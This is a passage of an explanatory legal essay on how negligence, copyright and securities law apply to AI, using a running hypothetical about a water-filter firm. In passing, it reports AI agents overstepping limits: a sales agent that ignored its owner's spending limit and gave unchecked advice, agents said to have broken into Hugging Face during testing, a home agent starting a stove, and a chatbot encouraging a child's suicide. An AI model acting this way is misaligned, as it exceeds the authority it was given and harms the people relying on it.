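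Judging the human user can be difficult too. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies Hand's formula to a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns no doctor can see. The doctors cannot check such a finding by looking at the scan, so the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity". People also trust machines too much. In a 2016 experiment Htin describes, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Requiring a person to approve every output may impose a large burden without making the system much safer.

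The formula still works if the court considers a precaution that people can take. The hospital could run the tool on several hundred old scans from patients whose later diagnoses it knows, and count the tool's mistakes. The cost would be low enough that a hospital that skipped this test would look careless.

Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer had followed a recognised safety standard. US courts would probably not go that far without a statute. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that complying with a standard almost never settled the question of liability and that ignoring one was rarely enough to establish it. They expect courts to treat AI standards mostly as evidence, partly because the standards are appearing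 before people have much experience of accidents.

### A human, a computer or everybody

Rane would hold the system's own conduct to at least the standard we expect of a reasonable human doing the same job. Rane considers the type of mistake as well as the number, including whether a person could have understood the mistake and limited the damage. A history of erratic behaviour would not excuse an AI system, just as stupidity did not excuse Menlove. Jurors already know the human standard, and using it would meet Ayres and Balkin's demand that a switch to software should not lower the standard. But it is too lenient for tasks that machines do much better than people. Nobody would accept a calculator that made as many mistakes as a careful clerk, which may be why Rane treats the human standard as a minimum.

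The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed a "reasonable computer" standard in 2018. If a supplier shows that its system is safer than a reasonable person, courts would apply negligence law to the system's conduct instead of holding the supplier strictly liable. They could compare the system with the customary, average or safest technology for the job. Abbott also expected courts to eventually measure people against computers.

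*The Reasonable Person in the Future* (2024) examines proposals of this kind and a more radical one that would use big data to give everybody a personal standard, as Menlove wanted for himself.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system should count as negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Diamantis argues that comparing it only with humans sets the standard too low, and that many fields have too few AI systems to provide a baseline on their own.

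Suppose humans have 4 accidents per million miles and AI systems have 2. When humans drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8

The table shows what happens to a system with 3.5 accidents per million miles as other AI systems take over more of the driving. (It covers so few miles itself that it does not affect the averages.)

| Share of miles driven by humans | Combined accident rate | Result for a system at 3.5 |
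|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | Passes |
| 90% | 3.8 | Passes |
| 50% | 3.0 | Fails |
| 10% | 2.2 | Fails |

The system becomes negligent without any change to its software. Diamantis intends this, since the standard should rise as technology improves, and a company can usually update the software or take the vehicle off the road.

Diamantis also argues that the standard would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. Whether it would depends on how people would travel without the algorithm. If the company withdraws the system that has 3.5 accidents per million miles and its passengers switch to AI systems that have 2, accidents fall by 1.5 per million miles. If they go back to driving themselves, at 4, accidents rise by 0.5. Even when humans drive 90% of the miles, a system at 3.9 would fail the standard, although it is slightly safer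 than the people it would replace.

### Counting crashes

Driving has better accident data than most activities, but comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers is still hard. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes of driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That summary was published by IIHS, the insurance industry's road safety institute, where the three researchers work. To account for the difference in reporting, they read the description of each crash and decided whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met this test. The comparison therefore depended on the researchers' judgment of what a reasonable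 person would do, and they call their method unsustainable as driverless fleets grow.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 reportable crashes per million driverless miles in four cities, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was less data. Across the four cities, its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

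Waymo reports in newer figures that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The company adjusted the benchmark for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available.

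Waymo would easily pass Diamantis's test. In the institute's study, people drove about 222 billion miles and Waymo about 50 million, so the combined rate was almost the same as the human rate.

But the human rate includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a system that beats it may still crash more often than a reasonable driver would. To match Waymo's 1.28, a careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average one. Some people may manage that, but crash records do not identify them.

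British law uses the more demanding comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard helps determine which vehicles may drive themselves. Compensation for crashes falls under a separate 2018 statute, which normally requires the insurer to pay people injured by a self-driving car.

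Those two decisions need different evidence. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". This is good advice for a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but a court has to decide about one crash. A human driver who runs a red light after thirty years without an accident is still negligent. Under the combined rate, somebody hit by a driverless car that ran the same light would lose the lawsuit if the car's fleet had a good record. Rane's standard handles that case better, because a jury could find that any careful driver would have stopped.

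### Harms that are rare or uncounted

A new system may have had too few accidents for a reliable estimate of its accident rate. Suppose the true rate is 3.5 accidents per million miles and the limit is 3.0. In its first million miles, the system would have three accidents or fewer about 54% of the time and so appear to meet the standard. Over 100 million miles, it would pass by luck less than 1% of the time, but by then it would have had about 350 accidents.

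The difficulty with chatbots is that nobody counts their mistakes or their opportunities to make them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) offers a framework for systems that collect reports of harm and near misses. Such reports would be valuable because a developer who had read several about the same failure could hardly call it unforeseeable. But calculating a failure rate would also require a count of all the conversations in which that failure could have happened. Driverless cars have this problem too. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

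Many bad answers also go unreported. A customer whose filter does not remove nitrate may never find out, because nitrate has no taste or smell.

### Harm that nobody predicted

A defendant is liable only for harm that somebody could have foreseen, and the responsibility gap would arise from this requirement in a negligence case. Courts have usually interpreted foreseeability broadly. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), which Rane describes, a young worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, causing the machine to explode. The employer was liable even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because an explosion is the known danger of using gasoline near a flame.

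The outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that runs the devices in a home and turns on the electric stove while the resident is asleep, setting fire to something flammable nearby. The injured resident will describe this as a malfunction that caused a fire, and the developer as a strange sequence of decisions that no one had seen before.

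Abungu worries most about courts that consider foreseeability when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care at all. In the United States, judges decide about duty and usually leave breach and causation to the jury, so a judge who thinks the harm too strange can end the case before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes three steps for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents:

- Courts should keep the existing rules where these already favour injured people.
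- At the duty stage, they should treat it as generally foreseeable that such agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or misuse.
- They should still examine the detailed facts when deciding about breach and causation, so that developers do not pay for every freak accident.

Gabriel Weil has suggested a similarly broad view of foreseeability, but at the later stage where courts decide how far liability should extend. Maarten Herbosch, another legal scholar, thinks the existing rules need only targeted refinements, and that it should be enough if a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. Abungu thinks neither gives a reason for favouring the injured person, and offers one based on developers' "abstraction choices". Abungu argues that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose performance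 over designs people could understand, so developers should not benefit from that unpredictability.

This goes a little too far for large language models, since nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that people can fully predict. But the developer chose to release the model and let it control a stove without asking anyone. That choice supports Abungu's rule whether or not a better design was possible. The injured resident would still have to prove a breach, for example by showing that the agent could have asked for confirmation before turning on anything hot.

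### Repairing negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence, which many scholars would replace with strict liability or product liability. One AI model can work as a chatbot, a programmer and a sales agent, and it can do harm without being sold, if someone steals it or its developer uses it internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face. Product liability may not cover such cases, but the duty to take reasonable care can. Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence takes better account of a model's benefits to people who do not pay for it, and that stricter rules might suppress those benefits.

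Negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent may have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan would fix this by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Pell's investor could then sue the developer over the false email without proving that anyone intended to deceive him, but he would still have to show that the developer was careless.

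The other weakness is that carelessness is expensive to prove. When a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow such an inference for some accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window.

The inference is weaker for a widely used chatbot. If a careful developer's model fails this badly once in 100 million conversations, a billion conversations will produce about ten failures, and each will look like proof of carelessness. Jurors could reject the inference, but they might seldom do so when a child has died. The rule could therefore come close to strict liability for the worst failures. That may be acceptable, since the developer, unlike the family, can spread the cost over a billion conversations.

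Ramakrishnan's strongest reservation applies to all liability rules. A developer that investigates a new danger creates evidence against itself, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage research into risks that outsiders know little about. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before anyone gets hurt, that developers are investigating these risks properly.

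### Radios on tugboats

So far the defendant has been someone who used or built AI. A person who could have used AI but didn't might also be negligent.

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges ran into a storm off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard a storm warning in time to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable. Common practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

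Doctors may soon face the same argument. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

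These are large differences, and the emergency cases matter more for negligence, since hospitals usually send the very hard cases to specialists. The system clearly beat the generalists at the study's task. But a hospital would not necessarily be careless for doing without it, because the simulation did not measure what happens to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

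Hand's formula shows what that study needs to find out. Suppose an AI second opinion costs $20 per patient and prevents one serious mistake per thousand patients, with an average loss of $100,000. It saves $100 per patient, so leaving it out looks negligent. But if its false alarms lead to another $90 of unnecessary tests per patient, the true burden is $110 and the hospital can reasonably do without it. (All these figures are invented.)

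Malpractice law would also delay liability for doctors who don't use AI. Courts traditionally judge doctors by what their profession normally does, as Hurwitz and Lu note, so when doctors generally ignore a useful device, they are better protected than tug owners were. They could lose that protection fairly quickly once most hospitals use AI for diagnosis.

Human drivers are a harder case than the tug owner, who could buy a radio, because they can't buy a computer's reaction time. If courts held people to the standard of a reasonable computer, as Abbott foresaw, someone who braked as fast as humanly possible might be negligent for hitting a pedestrian whom a Waymo would have avoided. That would amount to strict liability for driving yourself. Legislators may one day want this rule, but they should adopt it openly, after considering the people who live where no driverless taxi operates.

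### The carbon cartridge

Pell Water owed a duty of care to the customer, who had mentioned a new baby and was relying on advice from its website. Nitrate in well water is widely known to be dangerous to infants, so the illness was foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular wrong answer.

The parents' best argument is that Joan Pell herself was careless. Suppose forty customers a year ask about nitrate and the agent gets 5% of the answers wrong, or two a year. If one in twenty of those wrong answers makes a child ill, at an average cost of $60,000, the expected loss is $6,000 a year (2 × 0.05 × $60,000). Pell could have told the agent to open the data sheet before recommending a cartridge. That might not have been enough, since the agent also ignored her spending limit, but for perhaps $300 she could have had the website show the manufacturer's list of removable substances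 next to every recommendation. On these invented figures, she clearly should have done so, even if the risk had been ten times smaller.

The agent's own conduct also falls short of a careful person's. A careful shop assistant who did not know which cartridge removes nitrate would have looked it up, especially for a baby. A reasonable computer would have done so too, since an AI agent can open a data sheet in seconds. Diamantis's test cannot be applied here, because nobody knows how often shop assistants or AI agents give wrong advice about nitrate. If those rates were known and the agent was right more often than people, it would pass even though it skipped the obvious check.

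The parents should therefore win against Pell Water, provided they can prove that nitrate made the baby ill and that they would have bought a suitable filter if the agent had recommended one. The company may argue that the parents should have read the data sheet. In most states that argument could only reduce their compensation, and it is weak against people who had just asked the seller. A general notice in the chat window that AI can make mistakes would not help the company much either, because the company put the agent there to help customers choose.

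If the company cannot pay, the parents can sue Pell personally, because a director is normally liable for injuries caused by her own carelessness. They have a weaker case against the developer. Abungu's rule would establish that the developer owed them a duty, and under Ramakrishnan's rule the jury might infer carelessness from the answer itself. But the developer supplied a general model and did not choose to let it advise parents about well water without a data sheet to consult.

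## Copyright: who is the author?

A rival firm has copied the watercolour-style drawings in Pell Water's brochure, and Joan Pell wants to stop it. In the negligence case, a court could compare the AI agent's work with what a careful person would have done, but here it would have to decide whether a person made the drawings, because US copyright initially belongs to a human author.

Copyright exists from the moment somebody creates a work, but Americans generally have to register it with the US Copyright Office before they can sue. Much of the American argument about AI and authorship has therefore been about what people write on their registration forms.

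### Looking at the picture

For a long time, judges could usually tell whether a work qualified for copyright by looking at it. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a small phone company's directory. The US Supreme Court held that an alphabetical list of names lacks even the small degree of creativity that copyright requires, and it did not need to ask who had sorted the names to decide this. The Court gave the company no credit for its hard work in collecting them.

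*Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884) had tested the assumption behind this approach a century earlier. A printing company had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde and argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. Sarony won because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. Those choices showed in the picture, and only a person could have made them.

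Pell's drawings would easily pass if a court judged them by appearance, but appearance is no longer good evidence of a human author. The dispute therefore shifts to how they were made.

### A machine on the application form

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his "Creativity Machine" as the only author and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal on March 18, 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

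The judges relied on the Copyright Act as a whole. An author immediately owns the copyright, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and the author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions, but machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". The judges conceded that no single provision was decisive. For example, an author need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books although the law barred them from owning the copyright.

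The history supported the same conclusion. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the current act. In 1978, a commission created by Congress compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, calling it an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. That description fits AI agents poorly, but the judges used it to work out what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, and later changes in computers don't affect that meaning.

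Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee, since the law often treats an employer as the author of what its staff create. The judges replied that a human must still have created the work. They did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

On March 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the justices can still take up the question later.

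Thaler might have done better to claim that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The judges did not consider that argument because he had not made it to the Copyright Office. They added that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI. According to a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, the ruling is likely to have little practical effect because applicants can name the person who used the AI as the author. If Thaler had named himself as the author and not mentioned the machine, the Office might well have registered the same picture.

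### Prompts, choices and edits

Most people who use AI do name themselves as the author, and the U.S. Copyright Office then has to decide how much of the work is theirs. The Office's general position, given in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), is that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

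Typing a prompt does not normally meet that standard. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, and the Office regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas. It illustrated this with an AI image of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists the details that the prompt did not specify: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and an incongruous human hand. In the Office's view, writing more prompts does not help because the user still doesn't control how the system turns them into a picture.

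A person can get copyright protection in other ways. If she draws something and feeds it into the system, she keeps her rights in whatever parts of the drawing remain visible in the output. She can also claim copyright in her creative selection or arrangement of AI material, or in her creative changes to it. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the Office thinks some works will qualify when the user selects regions of an image and has the system redo them with a new prompt.

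These rules follow an earlier decision about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, recounted in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. In 2023 the Office cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one that covered her text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

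The Office's conclusion about prompts depends on the technology. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Office's qualification, "given current generally available technology". Image generators have since become much better at changing one detail without altering the rest. Someone who spends an afternoon telling a system to raise the cat's left paw, narrow its eyes and redden the robe determines much of the expression, even though every instruction is a prompt.

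### Six hundred prompts

Jason Allen is testing the Office's position in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. That September he applied to register it, named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from national news coverage of the picture that he had used Midjourney.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Allen's method. He entered prompts at least 624 times and got four images each time, or some 2,500 in all. He picked one, asked for variations and picked again. He then corrected flaws in Photoshop and used software to increase the resolution. He would not show the Office his prompts, but said they covered matters such as subject, genre, tone, colours and composition.

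The Office accepted that his Photoshop work had added something creative and offered to register that part if he disclaimed the rest. He refused and sued. In court papers quoted in Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he claims "a very high degree of direct creative involvement" in generating the image.

Government lawyers compare Allen to a client who tells a professional what he wants. In one case they cite, a woman who had described her company's needs to programmers was not an author of the program. In another, a man who had given a printer detailed directions for combining maps could be the author, because the printer had only followed his directions. In the government's view, Midjourney made too many decisions of its own to resemble the printer.

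Comparing Allen to a client is convincing as far as he is concerned, but it has an odd result. When a client hires a human illustrator, the illustrator is the author and can sell the copyright to the client. If Allen is only a client, his picture has no author, and anybody may copy the parts Midjourney made.

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen replies that the Office applies a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. He has a point, since a street photographer may take hundreds of frames and keep the one in which a stranger happens to jump over a puddle. But she chose where to stand and when to press the button, and those choices fixed what is in the frame. Allen's best evidence would be prompts that fixed comparable details, but he withheld his prompts from the Office. His use of 624 prompts helps him much less,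 because effort does not count toward copyright under *Feist*.

Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and they had finished making their arguments by early 2026. The judge had apparently not ruled by early December. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough.

### Chinese courts and the missing drafts

Chinese courts have been more willing to credit the user, though not at first. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court held that text generated automatically by software was not a work, because copyright protects what natural persons create. Later that year a court in Shenzhen protected a news article written by software from the technology company Tencent. The court relied on choices Tencent's staff had made beforehand, such as which data and templates to use and what would trigger an article.

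In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image because the user had written detailed prompts and adjusted them repeatedly. The court called this an "intellectual investment". Allen has offered similar evidence in the United States, where the Copyright Office found it insufficient.

In rulings that became public in 2025, judges were stricter about proof and wanted records from the time of creation. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, rejected a designer's claim to AI images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The designer could neither recreate the images nor produce original records of how the prompts and settings had changed. The Beijing Internet Court then rejected a claim to an AI image of a cat-themed pendant, where the claimant offered only a later reconstruction of the process.

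These rulings are consistent with *Li v. Liu*, since a user can still get copyright protection through her choices and adjustments. But she now has to prove that she made them, and a user who threw away her drafts may lose a copyright she deserved.

### Why it pays to keep quiet

These rules work only if somebody knows that AI was involved. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. Allen's application did not mention the AI, and the Office noticed only because the picture was famous. The Office would probably have registered a similar image without question if it had never won a prize.

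The Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, so an applicant who discloses her use of AI can register her own contribution, but she has to disclaim any substantial part that the AI generated. If she doesn't mention the AI, her certificate will cover the whole work, and a court will presume that the certificate is correct until an opponent proves otherwise.

Knowingly making a false statement about an important fact in an application is a crime, but the maximum fine is only $2,500. The certificate is also useless in court if the applicant knew the application contained an error and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In 2022, the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* that an honest mistake about the law excuses an applicant just as a mistake about the facts does. Someone who sincerely believed that her prompts made her the author would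 therefore keep her certificate, though a court could still find that she wasn't the author.

Suppose a copier would pay an applicant $10,000 to settle a claim over some drawings, but there is a 10% chance that he discovers she hid her use of AI, in which case she gets nothing and pays the maximum fine of $2,500. On average she gains $8,750 (0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $2,500), while an honest applicant gains nothing from the same drawings. With these invented figures, hiding the AI is profitable until the chance of discovery reaches 80%. Lawyers' fees would lower that threshold, but the calculation also assumes she is fined, which would require prosecutors to take more interest in a $2,500 offence than they seem to.

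Software that detects AI material could raise the chance of discovery. Early text detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool within six months. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. By 2025 the best commercial products were much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, found that one could catch AI text reliably while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of human text.

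People are not very good at spotting AI images. In a 2025 Microsoft study, participants judged about 287,000 images and were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Microsoft said its detection software was right more than 95% of the time. All these figures concern older AI models, so they may overstate detection accuracy for the models of late 2026.

Even 95% accuracy would cause problems at the Copyright Office. Suppose that 100,000 of its 500,000 yearly applications conceal AI material, and that a detector classifies 95% of both the concealing and the honest applications correctly. It would catch 95,000 of the concealing applications but also flag 20,000 of the 400,000 honest ones, so about one flag in six would be wrong.

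Even a perfect detector would not settle authorship. It could show that AI had produced the pixels, but it would flag an illustrator who draws every line herself and has AI add the colour, just as it would flag Pell. A positive result is still a useful reason to ask an applicant for more information. If the dispute reaches court, the copier can demand the prompts and drafts, so concealing AI use is far riskier there than on the application form.

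### Four replacement tests

The Copyright Office's preferred test, human control over expression, matches the purpose of copyright fairly well because it rewards people for what they express and leaves the rest free. But that control is hard to measure. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) quotes a commentator who asks of a prompt's contribution, "How do you determine it, and who determines it?"

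Mukherjee and Chang, who also proposed operational agency, think that in many cases nobody can. They describe a scholar whose earlier prompts to an AI research agent emphasised comparisons between countries' constitutions, and the agent starts adding foreign cases unasked. If she reads them and builds her next argument on them, the idea came from the agent, but the agent was imitating her, and she has since been learning from it.

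If human and machine contributions are this entangled, a rule that protects only the human parts fails, because nobody can identify them. A rule that ignores who contributed what would treat a novelist who had help with one chapter like someone who typed a single sentence. A compromise that applied one rule to works whose contributions can be separated and another to the rest would leave the parties fighting over which kind of work they had, and Mukherjee and Chang see no reliable way to decide.

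They are right about some long collaborations. But the problem is smaller than they suggest, because in many disputed works the human's contribution is easy to separate from the AI's. The Office could compare Allen's picture before and after Photoshop, and Pell's whole contribution fits in one sentence and two page numbers.

A second test would require records of how the work was made, as the recent Chinese rulings do, which would at least give a court something to examine. Mukherjee and Chang object that a log of prompts and outputs cannot show where an idea came from. A more practical objection is that an AI agent could forge a convincing history of sketches and revisions in a few minutes. Courts could give more weight to logs held by the AI company, which the user cannot easily alter. But if courts demand records only from people who admit using AI, they give people another reason not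 to admit it.

The third option is to protect the work without looking for a creative author. Under a British statute from 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Legislators could also create a weaker and shorter right, like the European Union's 15-year protection for databases. Nobody would have to measure creativity, and people would have less reason to hide how they made the work.

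However, AI systems don't need an incentive to produce pictures, and one company could fill the internet with protected images at almost no cost. This would do less harm if the new right covered only copying, because a person who independently drew a similar cat would not infringe it. But she might have trouble proving that she hadn't copied, since she could have seen any of the millions of cat pictures online.

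Mukherjee and Chang propose the fourth test themselves. If reasonable record-keeping fails to separate the human's contributions from the AI's, the law would presume that the human who directed the work is its author. An applicant would have to identify that person, keep logs of prompts, edits and model versions, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the result. An opponent could overturn the presumption with clear evidence that the AI had worked alone, "without meaningful human orchestration".

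The word "meaningful" brings back much of the line-drawing they wanted to avoid. The incentives are a worse problem, because someone whose records show exactly which paragraphs the AI wrote would get less protection than someone whose records are unclear. Applicants would have good reason to run every sentence through a long chat until nobody could tell whether they or the AI had written it, and I expect lawyers would advise them to do so.

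### Deciding the brochure case

Pell wrote a one-sentence request, chose one of four versions and swapped two pages. The table shows who would own the drawings under each approach.

| Approach | Does Pell or her company own the drawings? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current US law, as the Copyright Office applies it | No | One sentence did not determine how any drawing looks |
| Recent Chinese rulings | Probably not | The records survive, but they show very little work |
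| British rule for computer-generated works | Probably | Pell arranged for the agent to make them |
| Mukherjee and Chang's presumption | Uncertain | Pell reviewed the result, but her contribution is easy to separate |

Under US law, then, she should lose. Her only plausible claim is to the arrangement of the pages, and moving two of them is probably too little to meet even the low standard in *Feist*. Even if a court accepted that claim, she would still lose, because the rival copied the drawings and not her page order. Her name on the back cover doesn't strengthen her case.

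She could still register the brochure as entirely her own work and send the rival a threatening letter, which might well succeed. If the rival contested her claim, its lawyers would ask for the agent's logs and find her one-sentence request. She would be safer sketching the next set of drawings herself and having the agent paint over them. She would then own the copyright in whatever remained visible of her sketches, regardless of their quality.

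## Securities law: whose efforts earn the profit?

Joan Pell has no copyright in the brochure drawings because her AI agent did the creative work. The agent also does almost all the work in Pell Water's rental pool, which might help her under securities law. The pool's tokens are investment contracts only if buyers expect profits from the efforts of others, and her lawyer could argue that software is not an "other". If a court agreed, she could sell $1 million of tokens to the public without registering the sale or giving buyers the financial information that registration requires.

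### Oranges and payphones

The buyers in *Howey* were in no position to run a citrus business. The U.S. Supreme Court described them as mostly business and professional people from outside Florida, many of them guests at a hotel that the Howey Company owned beside the groves. About three-quarters of them had bought less than five acres, and an acre was a single unfenced row of 48 trees. A sister company with 75 tractors usually took over the land for ten years, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profit. Owners could not enter the groves to harvest their own oranges for sale without the sister company's consent.

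The Court required a common enterprise whose profits come "solely from the efforts of others", but it did not define "common enterprise". Many judges look for a pool in which investors gain and lose together, while some accept a looser link between the investor's fortunes and the promoter's. Guenther (2025) argues in *Cryptocurrencies, NFTs and the Expanding Definition of "Investment Contract"* that the common enterprise requirement eroded for more than fifty years and that the SEC then ignored it in its cases about crypto tokens. Pell's pool meets even the strict version, since all the tokens share the same rents.

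Because of the word "solely", a promoter could escape the law by giving every buyer a small job. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit considered a company that sold self-improvement courses and paid buyers commissions for bringing in new customers. The court treated the scheme as a security because the company's efforts were "the undeniably significant ones". Later courts added that a promoter's clerical or administrative work does not count as significant.

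Courts also judge a deal by its economic reality rather than its label. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that "stock" in a New York housing cooperative was not a security, because people bought it to get a flat to live in. *SEC v. Edwards* (2004) concerned a company that sold people payphones and leased them back from the buyers for $82 a month. The company chose the sites, installed the phones and collected the coins. It argued that a fixed payment was not a profit, and the Court disagreed. The Justice Department's brief, *SEC v. Edwards*, quoted an earlier ruling that Congress meant to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called". Pell's "membership passes" differ from the payphone deals mainly in that her machines filter water and software chooses the sites.

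The citrus and payphone buyers could not do the work themselves or easily check it. The managers knew how the business was doing, and registration would have required them to tell the buyers before taking their money.

### Code, tokens and the people behind them

Well before AI agents could manage anything, crypto promoters were claiming that software had replaced managers. In 2016 a German company, Slock.it, released The DAO, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain meant to operate as an investment fund without conventional management. Buyers paid about $150 million in ether for tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund.

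In a 2017 report, the SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. Holders could vote only on proposals approved by "curators" whom Slock.it had chosen, and they were too scattered and anonymous to organise. When a hacker diverted about a third of the fund, Slock.it's founders stepped in. The SEC brought no charges, but it had shown that it would look for people whose efforts investors relied on, even when code ran the fund.

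SEC staff turned this approach into a framework in 2019. They asked whether buyers relied on an "active participant", meaning a promoter, sponsor or other third party who did the essential management work. A dispersed community of users did not count, so token sellers had a good reason to look decentralised.

Judges then disagreed about whether a sale to someone who had never dealt with the promoter could be an investment contract. The crypto company Ripple had sold about $729 million of its XRP token directly to institutions and about $757 million to the public through exchanges. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan held that the direct sales were investment contracts and the exchange sales were not, because people on an exchange could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. Less than three weeks later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same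 court, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, another crypto company. The SEC and Ripple dropped their appeals in 2025, so no higher court resolved the disagreement.

*At the Intersection of Crypto and Howey* argues for judging each sale separately and concludes that resales of crypto tokens fall outside the Howey test. Rakoff's approach seems closer to economic reality, because a promoter's public promises also reach people who buy on an exchange.

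### The rules in late 2026

In March 2026, the SEC and the CFTC, the US commodities regulator, replaced the staff framework with *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. *Howey* is still binding, but the SEC now focuses on what the seller promised. A token that is not itself a security becomes subject to an investment contract when the seller promises "essential managerial efforts" from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. The investment contract ends once the seller has kept those promises, or once buyers can no longer reasonably expect the seller to keep them, for example because the seller has publicly abandoned the project. The seller may still be liable for earlier false statements.

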